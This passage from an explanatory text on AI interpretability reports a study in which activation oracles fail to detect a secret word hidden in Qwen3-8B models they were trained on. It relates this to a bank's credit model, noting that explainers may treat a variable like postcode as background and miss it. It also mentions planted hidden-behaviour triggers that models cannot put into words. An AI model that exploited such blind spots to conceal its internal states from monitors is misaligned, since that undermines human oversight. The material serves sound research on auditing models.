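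A description can also mislead by what it omits. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the language model Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on activations from these models and from the original Qwen3-8B, and asked each oracle for the secret word.

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model might be expected to become a specialist in reading that model. It became worse at finding "leaf". These are the results for models that gave helpful hints and whose training consisted entirely of the game:

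| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Oracle named the secret word | Oracle named it or something closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The figures for the original model are much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, partly because 90% of the training for their Taboo models was ordinary conversation. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to refuse requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences between them shrank.

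A simple classifier could still identify the missing secret word from the oracle's own activations, with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing among five words. The researchers then removed the effects of oracle training from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the secret word's probability the most, so those layers seem to help suppress it.

The blind spot was also specific to the word. When a target had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. Each oracle may have learned to ignore its secret because the secret was present throughout training but the questions were about other things. The experiments show where the suppression occurs but don't establish its cause, and they cover only one base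 model and five words.

The obvious way to build an explainer for the bank is to train it on activations from the bank's own model. If that model represents the applicant's postcode in every case, the explainer might learn to treat the postcode as background. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained their oracles on the original version of a model and applied them to later versions. This may avoid the problem if an original version exists.

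Autoencoders can also miss information, because each reads one layer at one position in the text at a time, and information can reach the output through other positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone planted in it. So if an explainer never mentions the postcode, the bank can't conclude that its model ignores postcodes.
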